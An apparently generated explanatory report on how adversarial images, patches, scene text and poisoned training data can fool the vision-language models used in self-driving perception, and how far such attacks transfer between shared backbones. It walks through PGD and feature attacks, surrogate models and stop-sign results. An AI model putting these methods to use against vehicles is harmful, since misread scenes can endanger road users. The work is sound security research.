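# The attack surface of general vision-language models in autonomous vehicle perception

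## What is a general vision-language backbone, and how can an image attack it?

A self-driving vehicle's perception software uses signals from cameras, and often lidar and radar, to work out where the lanes run, which shapes are pedestrians and whether the light ahead is red. For a long time, this software was a set of task-specific neural networks, such as one for detecting vehicles and another for reading traffic signs. Developers are now replacing some of these networks with vision-language models (VLMs), large networks that take images and text and produce text or, in a vehicle, a planned path. They usually adapt an existing VLM, trained on images and text from the web, rather than train one from scratch.

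An attacker can make a neural network give a wrong answer about an image by altering the image in specific ways, sometimes too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers have produced the same effect with stickers on road signs. If many vehicles run models derived from the same original, a pattern that fools one of them might fool many. That depends on which parts of the original model the vehicles share, how much each developer has retrained those parts, and how much the attacker knows about the resulting models.

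### One camera frame, two kinds of software

Apollo, an open-source driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, is a typical example of the older design. In version 3.0, the perception module has two main submodules, one for obstacles and one for traffic lights. The obstacle submodule marks the vehicles and pedestrians in each frame. A prediction module then estimates where each will move, a planning module chooses a path and speed, and a control module turns the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands. Traffic lights have separate software and, in version 2.0, also had their own cameras. According to Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, that version used a telephoto camera for distant lights and a wide-angle one for lights outside the telephoto's narrow view. Other systems add a network for lane lines, or one that combines camera and lidar data, and the survey *SoK* (2022) lists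 these as separate targets for attack.

In such a stack, a pattern that makes the obstacle network miss a truck doesn't necessarily affect the traffic-light network, which has its own weights. The error carries into planning, which relies on perception, but it has no obvious way to spread to the other perception networks.

The separation was never complete, though. The driving network in *AurigaNet* (2026) follows older designs in using one shared encoder with three output branches, for objects, lanes and drivable area. The shared encoder is the backbone, the large and usually pre-trained part of a network that turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers that later parts use.

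A VLM takes the sharing much further. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a public model made up of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Most VLMs have some version of these three modules.

The vision encoder first turns the image into tokens, which are sets of features that the language model processes much as it processes words. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes this step in NVIDIA's driving model. The encoder divides a frame of 448 by 280 pixels into 640 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes features for each. Merging the features of neighboring squares leaves 160 tokens.

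The projector, a small network, then converts the encoder's features into the format of the language model's word tokens. In Qwen3-VL, the projector has two layers and combines each two-by-two block of features into a single token. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so the language model receives more than the encoder's final output.

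The language model then processes the image tokens together with a text prompt and a record of the vehicle's recent motion. In Alpamayo-R1, it writes a short explanation of what the vehicle should do and why. A further component, the action expert, produces the path as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, a tenth of a second apart. The whole computation takes 99 milliseconds. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that the action expert draws on the stored internal state of every layer of the VLM, which covers both the image and the explanation. A disturbance in the image tokens can therefore affect the path without first showing up in the text.

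Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the chain as a formula:

$$y = f_p\big(f_l(f_v(x^v),\, f_t(x^t))\big)$$

Here $x^v$ stands for the images and $x^t$ for the text instruction. The vision encoder is $f_v$, the text tokenizer is $f_t$, the language model is $f_l$, and $f_p$ turns its output into an answer or a driving command. The projector sits between $f_v$ and $f_l$.

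The last step varies widely between models. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that write commands as text, output steering or waypoint values directly, score a set of candidate paths, or, like Alpamayo-R1, refine random noise into a path. It also distinguishes designs in which the VLM drives from dual-system designs, in which the VLM only advises and a separate planner makes the path. That planner can enforce physical and safety limits, so fooling the VLM in a dual-system vehicle does not necessarily cause a dangerous maneuver.

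All visual information passes through $f_v$, whatever the final step, so reading a sign, spotting a cyclist and planning a lane change all start from the same 160 tokens.

Developers build this way for accuracy and efficiency. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained an encoder at Meta on unlabeled images, then kept its weights fixed and attached separate outputs for separate tasks. The result beat specialized systems at object detection and at segmentation (labeling every pixel by what it belongs to). One pass through the encoder can serve several tasks, which saves computation on the limited computers that fit in a vehicle.

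Developers also share backbones. Qwen3-VL's encoder began as a public release of Google's SigLIP-2 encoder, and the driving model in *VLGA* (2026) builds on two sizes of Qwen3-VL. But driving models do not all use the same backbone. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) compares three research models for driving. Dolphins uses CLIP, OpenAI's widely copied encoder; OmniDrive uses EVA-02; and LeapVAD uses Qwen-VL, an ancestor of Qwen3-VL. The three also differ in their language models and in how they join vision to language. Manufacturers typically do not disclose what their vehicles run.

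### What the attacker changes

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small to notice, chosen to make a model err. Researchers limit its size with a budget, because otherwise an attacker could swap in a different picture. The most common budget caps the change to each pixel. Computers store a pixel's red, green and blue brightness as numbers from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 means that none of these numbers may change by more than 8, about 3% of the range. This is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. Some papers instead give an average measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a higher value means a fainter perturbation. At 40 dB, the typical change is about 2.5 levels out of 255.

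The standard method for finding a harmful perturbation within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats three steps:

1. Run the image through the model and compute the gradient, which tells for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the model's error.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the harmful direction.
3. Compare the result with the original image, and pull any pixel that has gone over budget back to the limit.

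In the notation of *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y_{\text{true}}))\big)$$

where $J$ is the error of a model with weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ is the size of the step, and $\Pi$ is the pulling back, or projection, into the budget $\epsilon$. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, ran 50 rounds at a budget of 8/255. PGD owes its standing to Madry and colleagues, who in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of their test images. From the results they argued that a model which withstands PGD should withstand any attack that works from gradients.

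An attacker can measure the model's error in its final output, such as the label it gives a traffic sign, or in the features its encoder computes. Attacking the output requires the complete model, including the part that performs the task, and the resulting perturbation suits that task and perhaps no other. An attacker who targets the features needs only the encoder and doesn't have to know what the features will be used for. Pulfer and colleagues subtract an average from the features of the original and altered images, then reduce the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Against PaliGemma, a VLM from Google, they used only the SigLIP encoder and not the much larger language model behind it. Feature attacks are therefore the natural choice against a public backbone, where the encoder is the only part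 an outsider can download.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "green" for a red light. Attacks on features differ in the same way, either pushing the features away from the original in any direction or steering them toward those of a chosen scene. This difference matters a lot on the road because a garbled answer may be easy to reject. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) reports that the designers of one selective attack complained that many earlier attacks damaged the scene so badly that the model gave no valid action.

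A perturbation of 8/255 is a digital attack that exists in an image file. To get it into a moving vehicle, an attacker would have to fit a device to the camera or break into the software behind it. Wang and colleagues name both routes. An attacker with that much access has easier ways of doing harm. Pulfer and colleagues also acknowledge that their perturbations stop working when the image is resized or flipped.

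A physical attack changes the scene instead, usually with an adversarial patch, which is a visible printed or displayed pattern. The patch has no pixel budget, but Fernandez and colleagues note that it is limited by the colors a printer can produce, the available size and position, and changes in light and viewing angle. In their simulated crosswalk scene, the patch hangs on a bus shelter and fills only 5–7% of the image's width when the vehicle has to decide. The designer has to optimize the patch for many such views at once. A high success rate with digital perturbations is weak evidence that a patch would succeed as often.

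Pixels and patches are two of four entry points in the research on driving VLMs that Bin Jahlan and colleagues review.

| Entry point | What the attacker alters | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The digital image, slightly, in whole or in part | Access to the camera or its data |
| Patches | The look of a sign, billboard, vehicle or road surface | A spot in the camera's view |
| Words in the scene | Text that the model reads and takes into account | A spot in the camera's view |
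| Poisoned training data | Examples that teach the model a wrong response to some trigger | A way into the training data |

An attacker can use words in an image against a VLM because, unlike an obstacle detector, a VLM can read. Poisoning happens before the vehicle is on the road. In one poisoning case that Bin Jahlan and colleagues describe, a faint reflection in the image triggered long answers, which delayed the model's response.

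### What the attacker knows

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target model's weights, and black-box otherwise. Standard PGD is white-box because it uses the target model's gradients, which can't be computed without the weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that white-box tests rest on very strong assumptions and are mainly useful for showing how a system holds up in the worst case.

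"Black-box" attackers can have different levels of access. Some can send images to the target and observe its answers, and NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Fernandez and colleagues assume their attacker can query models this way but can't find out which model a given vehicle runs. Wang and colleagues allow no queries to the target, arguing that an attacker has no practical way to query a vehicle in traffic.

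To attack a model without querying it, an attacker needs a surrogate model, which is another model that the attacker has and uses to design the attack. The attack transfers if it also works on the target model. For example, Bin Jahlan and colleagues designed video perturbations on LanguageBind, a public video encoder, and then tested them on Video-LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Dolphins.

NIST's middle category, gray-box, includes attackers who know how a system represents its input but not everything else about it. Outsiders are in roughly that position if a vehicle's encoder was adapted from a public one. They can download the public encoder, though not the vehicle's adapted version, and use it as a surrogate. This surrogate is closely related to the target, whereas previously it would have been an unrelated model.

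### Four kinds of reuse

An attack is reusable if the same pattern works again without redesign, which can happen in four easily confused ways.

Reuse across images means that one pattern works on many images. PGD in its plain form produces a perturbation for a single frame, but a car at 30 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to cover 30 meters, and in that time a camera running at ten frames a second records 36 different frames. NIST describes universal perturbations, which are single changes that cause errors when added to most images. To be useful, a roadside patch has to be universal in this sense, at least for one stretch of road.

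When a model is reused across tasks, one pattern can spoil several of its outputs, most directly when the tasks share an encoder. Pulfer and colleagues' feature attack damaged both classification and segmentation, whereas an attack designed for segmentation did much less damage to classification.

Transfer, in the strict sense, means reusing a patch on a model with different weights. Fernandez and colleagues measure it with a transfer rate, which is the patch's success on the new model divided by its success on the model it was made for. A transfer rate of 0.8 means that the patch was four fifths as successful on the new model, not that it fooled the new model 80% of the time.

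Reuse across vehicles means that the same patch works on different physical cars. Two cars from one fleet may run identical software but differ in the dirt on the lens, the camera's exposure or the lane from which they approach. Two cars from different manufacturers usually differ in all these ways and also run different models, so a patch that works on both has passed the hardest of these tests.

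The attack success rate is the share of attempts or video frames in which the target makes an error that counts as success, but papers count different errors. Fernandez and colleagues count frames in which the model shifts toward the unsafe action the attacker wanted, such as accelerating toward a pedestrian. Bin Jahlan and colleagues compare the words in the model's descriptions before and after the attack. A description can lose many of its words and still mention the pedestrian, so equal percentages from the two papers would not indicate equal danger.

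### Three ways of adapting a backbone

A developer who downloads a backbone has to adapt it to driving, usually in one of three ways. One is to freeze the backbone, which means keeping the downloaded weights unchanged and training only the parts around them. The encoder in the vehicle is then identical to the public one, so anyone with a copy of the public encoder has white-box access to the most widely shared part of the system.

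LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also leaves the original weights in place but adds small trainable matrices to them. A layer with weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are long and thin. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix $W$ holds about a million numbers. At rank 8, which Pulfer and colleagues used, $B$ and $A$ together hold 16,384, or 1.6% as many. This changes the layer's computation, but most of the computation still comes from the public model.

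Full fine-tuning retrains all the weights. It takes the most compute and can change the public model the most. Pulfer and colleagues tested attacks built on public encoders against adapted versions of those encoders, and full fine-tuning weakened the attacks far more than LoRA did.

One model can go through more than one of these. The Qwen team first froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens. They then unfroze everything and trained on more than two trillion. Qwen3-VL's encoder is therefore a heavily retrained version of SigLIP-2. But a vehicle developer who adopts Qwen3-VL and freezes its encoder will still be using an exact copy of a public encoder, because Qwen3-VL is public too. A vehicle's encoder should therefore be compared with the nearest public release, not with earlier ancestors. Wang and colleagues describe fine-tuning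 the entire model as the usual practice for driving VLMs, which is more reassuring than freezing the encoder.

### More reusable than what?

Concern about shared models predates driving VLMs. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" for large models that others adapt to many uses. They wrote that every adapted model inherits the defects of the original, a sentence that is often quoted, for instance in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025). Later in the paper, they write more cautiously that a common origin "might cause uniform failures" in adapted models. They call for research on how far it does and add that such uniformity is not inevitable.

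In vehicles, a general backbone has to be compared with the task-specific networks that VLMs are replacing, which were not independent of one another. Some already shared an encoder between tasks, and Siméoni and colleagues recall that developers were reusing features learned from ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, for other vision tasks long before VLMs existed. The cars in a fleet generally run the same software whatever its design, so a general backbone adds little reuse across vehicles within one fleet. It could add more between tasks, where a single encoder now replaces several networks, and between manufacturers, who used to train their own networks on their own data and may now start from the same downloaded model.

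Showing that some patch transfers between two driving VLMs therefore answers only half of the question, because it leaves open whether an attacker with the same knowledge and a patch of the same size would have had less success transferring an attack between task-specific networks.

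## Which vehicles use such backbones, and in what form?

By late 2026, driving software that includes a VLM is in use on public roads in at least two forms. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, trains its VLM using Google's Gemini and pairs it with a faster network that also uses lidar and radar. XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, sells cars in which one large model, which it describes as self-developed, turns camera video into driving actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family of driving models offers the clearest path from public weights to a vehicle, but in August 2026 NVIDIA still expected the first production cars with Alpamayo-derived software to be some months away.

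### Waymo

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two encoders. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time so that the car can react quickly. The second encoder, which Waymo calls the Driving VLM, uses camera images to interpret rare scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the lanes around it are clear, a system that only looks for free space would carry on, but the VLM can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The World Decoder then uses the output of both encoders to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path.

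Waymo's design falls between a VLM that drives and one that advises. According to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), the VLM passes both text and internal features to the decoder, so here too a disturbed image could affect the path without changing the text. The decoder also receives the fusion encoder's representation of the scene, which is partly based on lidar and radar. But the cameras feed both the VLM and the fusion encoder, so a pattern in the scene reaches the decoder through both. A separate validation layer in the car then checks the path.

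Google does not release Gemini's weights, so an outsider can't download the model that Waymo's VLM is based on. Waymo fine-tunes the VLM on its own driving data but does not disclose whether the vision encoder stays frozen. Waymo says its design allows end-to-end training, which can use errors in the final output to adjust every earlier part. A frozen encoder is therefore less likely, but still possible.

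The full model is too large for a car, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" network to reproduce what the larger "teacher" does, a method called distillation. The student in the car has the same overall structure as the teacher. Waymo also derives two other systems from the same foundation model: a simulator for training and testing, and a "Critic" that searches driving logs for mistakes. A comparison between manufacturers would miss this sharing within one company. If the Critic had the same blind spot as the driving model, it could overlook the errors it is meant to find.

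Tsui counts more than 170 million miles driven across Waymo's whole service without a human driver through December 2025. The figure doesn't show how many of those miles involved a VLM.

Waymo's *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds on Gemini to turn raw camera images directly into planned paths, detected objects and a map of the road. Waymo (2024) presented it as research, and it is simpler than the system in the company's robotaxis. It lacks that system's lidar and radar, so an attack that fooled EMMA would still face substantial obstacles in a Waymo robotaxi.

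### XPENG

XPENG uses its model for more of the driving. Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* describes VLA 2.0, the second version of XPENG's vision-language-action model, as a single network for visual, language and motion data. The earlier design used a language model as an intermediate translator, a step that VLA 2.0 removes. The system was in mass production by June 2026 (XPENG, 2026).

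XPENG trains each version on more than four trillion tokens, from hundreds of millions of video clips, and says the model has billions of parameters. That is roughly twice as many tokens as in the main training of Qwen3-VL. Tokens from different models aren't strictly comparable, but this is clearly far more training than a light adaptation of somebody else's network would need. The origin of the weights is still unclear, because XPENG's June announcement names neither the encoder nor any starting weights, and a company can call a model self-developed even if it began with a public encoder.

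The same software is meant to run in both Level 2 cars, which a human driver must supervise, and Level 4 robotaxis, which drive themselves within set conditions. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* describes the robotaxi's model as pure vision, with pilot operations planned for 2026 and a fully autonomous service by 2027. Because such a model takes no lidar or radar input, it has no other sensor readings to check against an attacked camera image, and the robotaxi will eventually have no attentive driver to intervene.

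XPENG's cars do not all run the same network, however. The most capable version needs several of the company's own Turing chips. For cars with one chip, CleanTechnica (2026) reports that XPENG changed the underlying architecture rather than just removing features, and named the result HybridViT. "ViT" usually stands for vision transformer, the type of network that most VLMs use as their encoder. If the name is accurate, the cheaper cars differ from the expensive ones in the encoder, which is the part that a feature attack targets. Leikeji also reports a distilled "Lite" version, due to roll out from September 2026. A pattern that fools a car running one version would then have to transfer, in the strict sense, to fool a car running another.

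A company can also share its model with other manufacturers. In February 2026, XPENG's chairman He Xiaopeng hinted that Volkswagen would be the first outside customer for VLA 2.0, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG VLA, Can Also Generate Revenue*. The two manufacturers' cars would then run closely related models, even if neither company had downloaded a public one.

### NVIDIA's Alpamayo

NVIDIA sells computers and software to carmakers and publishes the weights of its driving models. The model that *Alpamayo-R1* introduced in 2025 is now called Alpamayo 1 Nano. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, updated in August 2026, lists two successors, Alpamayo 1.5 Nano (10 billion parameters) and Alpamayo 2 Super (34 billion). Each builds on a model from Cosmos, NVIDIA's general line for robots and vehicles.

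Both of those Cosmos models come from Qwen3-VL. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* lists the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as the base of the model behind Alpamayo 1.5, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that the model behind Alpamayo 2 Super started from the 32-billion-parameter version. The newest Alpamayo therefore builds on Cosmos 3, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which builds on Google's SigLIP-2 encoder. Anyone can download all four models.

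Retraining has changed the encoder. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA trained it jointly with the rest of the network, using about 24 million samples for the part that interprets images and text. NVIDIA also adjusted the vision encoder's weights when it trained the first Alpamayo for driving, according to *Alpamayo-R1*. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reports that the latest round of training used roughly 115,000 hours of driving video, but does not specify whether the encoder was trainable during it. An attacker doesn't need to repeat this retraining, because the Alpamayo weights are public. The license permits commercial use and fine-tuning, so a carmaker and an attacker can start from the same weights.

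NVIDIA describes the published Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centers, from which developers distill student models for the vehicle. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, is too large for the in-vehicle computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. It needed about 76 GB of memory in NVIDIA's test with seven cameras, and Thor has 64 GB. The first Alpamayo was small enough for NVIDIA to install in a test car, and it drove the car through city streets without human intervention.

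NVIDIA offers two ways to distill a student, and the choice may matter for security. With output supervision, the student learns to give the same paths and answers as the teacher, but its encoder can work quite differently. With feature supervision, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features. A pattern that distorts those features in the teacher seems more likely to distort them in this student than in one trained on outputs. Carmakers have not disclosed which method they will use. Some developers may use Alpamayo only to label their video or grade their own models, in which case their cars will contain no network derived from its weights.

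The developer also chooses what the student does. Alpamayo produces a complete path, but Alpamayo 2 Super can also output short instructions such as "yield" or "change lanes" for a conventional planner to carry out. Two companies could therefore use the same teacher to train different students, one that drives the car itself and one that gives instructions to a planner. The published models use no lidar or radar, though a carmaker can add those sensors elsewhere in the vehicle.

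NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. Users had downloaded the models more than 600,000 times by August 2026, but Marco Pavone, who directs NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles, cautions against treating downloads as production use. NVIDIA names Lucid, JLR and Uber as companies that have shown interest in Alpamayo. A much longer list, which includes General Motors, Toyota, Mercedes-Benz and BYD, covers partners for NVIDIA's vehicle computers and sensor platform, so being on it does not mean a company uses Alpamayo.

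| System | Stage in late 2026 | Backbone | Vision encoder | What the VLM does | Sensors behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's robotaxis | In service | Private, trained using Gemini | Not disclosed whether frozen | Supplies features to a shared decoder | Cameras, lidar, radar |
| EMMA (Waymo) | Research | Private, built on Gemini | Model fine-tuned for driving | Drives | Cameras |
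| XPENG VLA 2.0 | In cars on sale; robotaxi pilot planned for 2026 | Self-developed; starting weights not announced | Not named in the announcement | Drives | Cameras in the robotaxi |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano and 2 Super | Published as teachers | Public, from Qwen3-VL by way of Cosmos | Retrained with Cosmos 3; final round not stated for 2 Super | Produces a path; 2 Super can also advise a planner | Cameras |
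| Students distilled from Alpamayo | First cars expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Derived from a public teacher | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |

### The models that attack researchers use

Researchers who want to attack a driving model need one they can run, which rules out Waymo's and XPENG's. Fernandez and colleagues chose three open models that use only cameras, and the table gives the components they list for each.

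| Model | Vision encoder | Language model | Parameters | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | CLIP ViT-L/14 | MPT-7B | 7.5 billion | Free-form text |
| OmniDrive | EVA-02-L | LLaMA2-7B | 7.6 billion | Structured text and 3D information |
| LeapVAD | Qwen-VL-7B | Qwen1.5-1.8B and GPT-4 | 8.8 billion, plus GPT-4 | Text from two reasoning processes |

OmniDrive connects vision to language with a projector much like the one in Qwen3-VL. Dolphins instead uses cross-attention, which lets layers of the language model retrieve relevant image features. LeapVAD differs from the others because the component listed in its encoder column is a complete VLM with its own encoder, and because it relies on GPT-4, which OpenAI runs on its own servers.

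It is also unclear which encoder LeapVAD uses. Fernandez and colleagues list it as Qwen-VL but elsewhere group LeapVAD with Dolphins as a model based on CLIP. These descriptions could both be correct if Qwen-VL's encoder is of the CLIP type, but even then the encoders in LeapVAD and Dolphins would not necessarily have the same weights. This matters because Fernandez and colleagues found that patches carry over especially well between the two models and attribute this to a shared encoder.

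The research models are close in size to the smaller Alpamayos, but CLIP and LLaMA2 are several generations older than Qwen3-VL. The research models mainly describe a scene or recommend an action in words, while Alpamayo and VLA 2.0 produce the motion itself. In the tests by Fernandez and colleagues, each model received images from one forward-facing camera, while NVIDIA's published examples for Alpamayo 2 Super use six. A patch on a bus shelter takes up a smaller share of a six-camera model's input, although the front camera may still matter most in a decision to brake. Waymo's cars also use lidar, radar and a validation layer, none of which these tests include.

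Most of these differences probably make the research models easier to attack than production cars. The effect of distillation is harder to judge, because a small student might lose some of its teacher's weaknesses or develop new ones from having less capacity. The published Alpamayo models give researchers a much closer stand-in for commercial software than Dolphins or OmniDrive, but a successful attack on one of them would still be an attack on the teacher rather than on a distilled student.

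### How much do developers share?

Models that outsiders can inspect share backbones to a considerable extent, and much of this sharing traces back to Alibaba. Both of the newer Alpamayo models and the research model VLGA derive from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and LeapVAD uses an earlier Qwen-VL. When NVIDIA compared backbones of different sizes for the first Alpamayo, the two larger ones were versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and the smallest combined Meta's DINOv2 encoder with a Qwen language model.

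Waymo and XPENG, whose vehicles are already on the road, each train their own model, and neither has named a public model as its starting point. So far, no two competing fleets are confirmed to run models derived from the same public encoder. That could change within months if two or more carmakers distill their software from Alpamayo.

That outcome isn't certain even if Alpamayo succeeds commercially, because NVIDIA designed Alpamayo to work with any off-the-shelf VLM. NVIDIA is also preparing Edge, a small Cosmos 3 model for use on devices, whose language model it trained from scratch instead of starting from Qwen. The Cosmos 3 model best suited to a vehicle's computer may therefore be the least related to the public models that attackers know best.

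A backbone can also spread through a supplier's contract, as in XPENG's arrangement with Volkswagen. An attacker would then be unable to download the weights and would need some other surrogate. But a pattern that did work might affect both brands, and a count of public backbones would not reveal that risk.

Three developers are too few to represent the industry. Tesla, Wayve, Mobileye and Li Auto also develop driving software, and their choices could change the overall pattern. The sources above give limited information about Wayve and Li Auto only. According to NVIDIA, Wayve, a British company, is not an Alpamayo partner and appears in NVIDIA's material only as the author of a test, LingoQA. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng et al., 2026) lists Li Auto's use of a VLM to recognize driving scenarios as an example from practice. This suggests that the VLM advises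 another system, but the description alone doesn't establish how much control the VLM has or whose weights it started from.

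## How far did attacks travel between task-specific perception systems?

Researchers had been transferring attacks between perception networks for years before VLMs reached vehicles, but the results varied widely. In one lab test, an altered stop sign fooled a second detector about as often as the one it was designed to fool. When another team tried published sign attacks on commercial cars, 2 of 30 combinations succeeded.

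### Why separately trained networks share weaknesses

If two developers each train a good stop-sign classifier, the classifiers will have different weights but agree about almost every photograph. They may also respond similarly to small changes in a photograph, so an attacker with access to only one of them could use it to find changes that fool the other.

Suppose the attacker has network A and wants to fool network B. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the two networks' gradients. One PGD step $\delta$ of size $\epsilon$, designed on A, changes B's error by approximately

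$$g_B \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i g_{B,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{A,i})$$

Every pixel value for which the two gradients have the same sign adds to B's error, and every other one reduces it. If all the gradients are the same size and 55% of the signs agree, the step does 10% as much damage to B as to A. Random noise with the same budget would typically do less than 0.2% of the step's damage to A, because its effects mostly cancel out over the roughly 376,000 values in a frame of 448 by 280 pixels in three colors. A slight resemblance between two networks therefore makes an attack far more damaging than random noise, though the attack may still be too weak to change B's answer.

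The best-known explanation for the resemblance is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. They argue that images contain many faint patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but nothing in training for accuracy alone stops a network from using them.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers perturbed each training photograph until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. For example, they perturbed a photograph of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They then trained a new network only on these apparently mislabeled images. It classified about 63% of unaltered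 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could not have learned this from the visible dogs and cats, since the labels contradicted them. It must have learned from the perturbations, so the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

On this account, fragile features belong to the data as much as to any one network. Two companies that film similar roads and train for the same task will tend to learn many of the same features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will harm both companies' networks. Preetum Nakkiran (2019) showed that this account is incomplete by constructing perturbations that fool one network but hardly transfer to others, which means some weaknesses are specific to one set of weights.

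If the explanation is broadly right, attacks should transfer best between networks that do the same task, were trained on similar data and have similar designs. It also gives a reason to expect more transfer between networks that share a backbone, because they would have features in common even if their developers used different driving data. It is harder to say how similar two networks' internal features must be for an attack to transfer, and this question matters more for VLMs.

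### From digital noise to stop signs

The early measurements of transfer used digital images. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed a single perturbation, within a limit of 10/255, that changed the output of the image classifier VGG-19 on about 78% of new images. The same perturbation changed the outputs of five other classifiers on more than 53% of images each.

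That attack was untargeted. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017) that targeted attacks transferred much less often. The second network often made a mistake, but rarely the one the attacker wanted.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign in every lab photograph and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. The result became the standard illustration of the danger such attacks pose to self-driving vehicles. But the attack was white-box, and the classifier received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a vehicle has to find the sign first.

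In *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported that signs from an early version of that work did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, two standard object detectors that search the whole frame.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt et al., 2018) introduced an attack that made YOLOv2 miss a traffic sign, and tested whether it transferred to Faster R-CNN, which had not been used to design it. In the lab, YOLOv2 missed the altered signs in over 85% of frames, and Faster R-CNN missed a poster version in 85.9%. Outdoors, YOLOv2 missed the poster version in 72.5% of frames and Faster R-CNN missed it in 40.2%. The ratio of Faster R-CNN's miss rate to YOLOv2's therefore fell from about 1 in the lab to 0.55 outdoors.

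A perception system can miss a stop sign in a video frame without causing the car to fail to stop. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Ningfei Wang, Luo and colleagues tested representative stop-sign attacks from earlier papers against complete driving systems, and none caused a system-level effect such as a traffic violation. One reason was that the earlier designs had not accounted for how large a sign appears at the distances where a car has to begin braking. The attacks worked much better after Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned them to correct for this, so the earlier failures were due to the design of the attacks and not to a lasting protection.

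### Commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial car. Researchers designed altered speed-limit signs without access to the car's software, printed them and drove past. The signs consistently fooled the car's recognition system in real driving. This showed that such an attack was possible, but gave little evidence of how many cars it would work on.

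*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) provides the best evidence on how well attacks transfer between task-specific systems. It tested other groups' published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of several commercial cars. Some of these attacks hide a real sign, and others make the system report a sign that isn't there. In the original papers, the attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% on academic models. On the commercial systems, 2 of 30 combinations of attack and system succeeded (6.67%).

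Nearly all the combinations of sign and car failed, but where an attack did work, it could work every time. The 7% average therefore doesn't mean that each car faced a 7% risk from each sign. Only two combinations succeeded, so no attack can have worked on more than two systems, which means the test found almost no reuse between manufacturers.

The researchers identified a likely cause, which they call spatial memorization. A system with this design keeps a recognized sign in memory until the car has passed it, even if the sign goes out of the camera's view. They found this design in three of the four cars they checked for it.

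Memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work from the moment the sign becomes readable until the car passes it. If the attack fools the network in a share $p$ of frames, and frames are independent, the sign stays hidden for all $n$ frames with probability $p^n$. A camera records 36 frames in the last 30 meters at 30 km/h, so a patch that works in 95% of frames would have only a 16% chance of hiding the sign in all of them.

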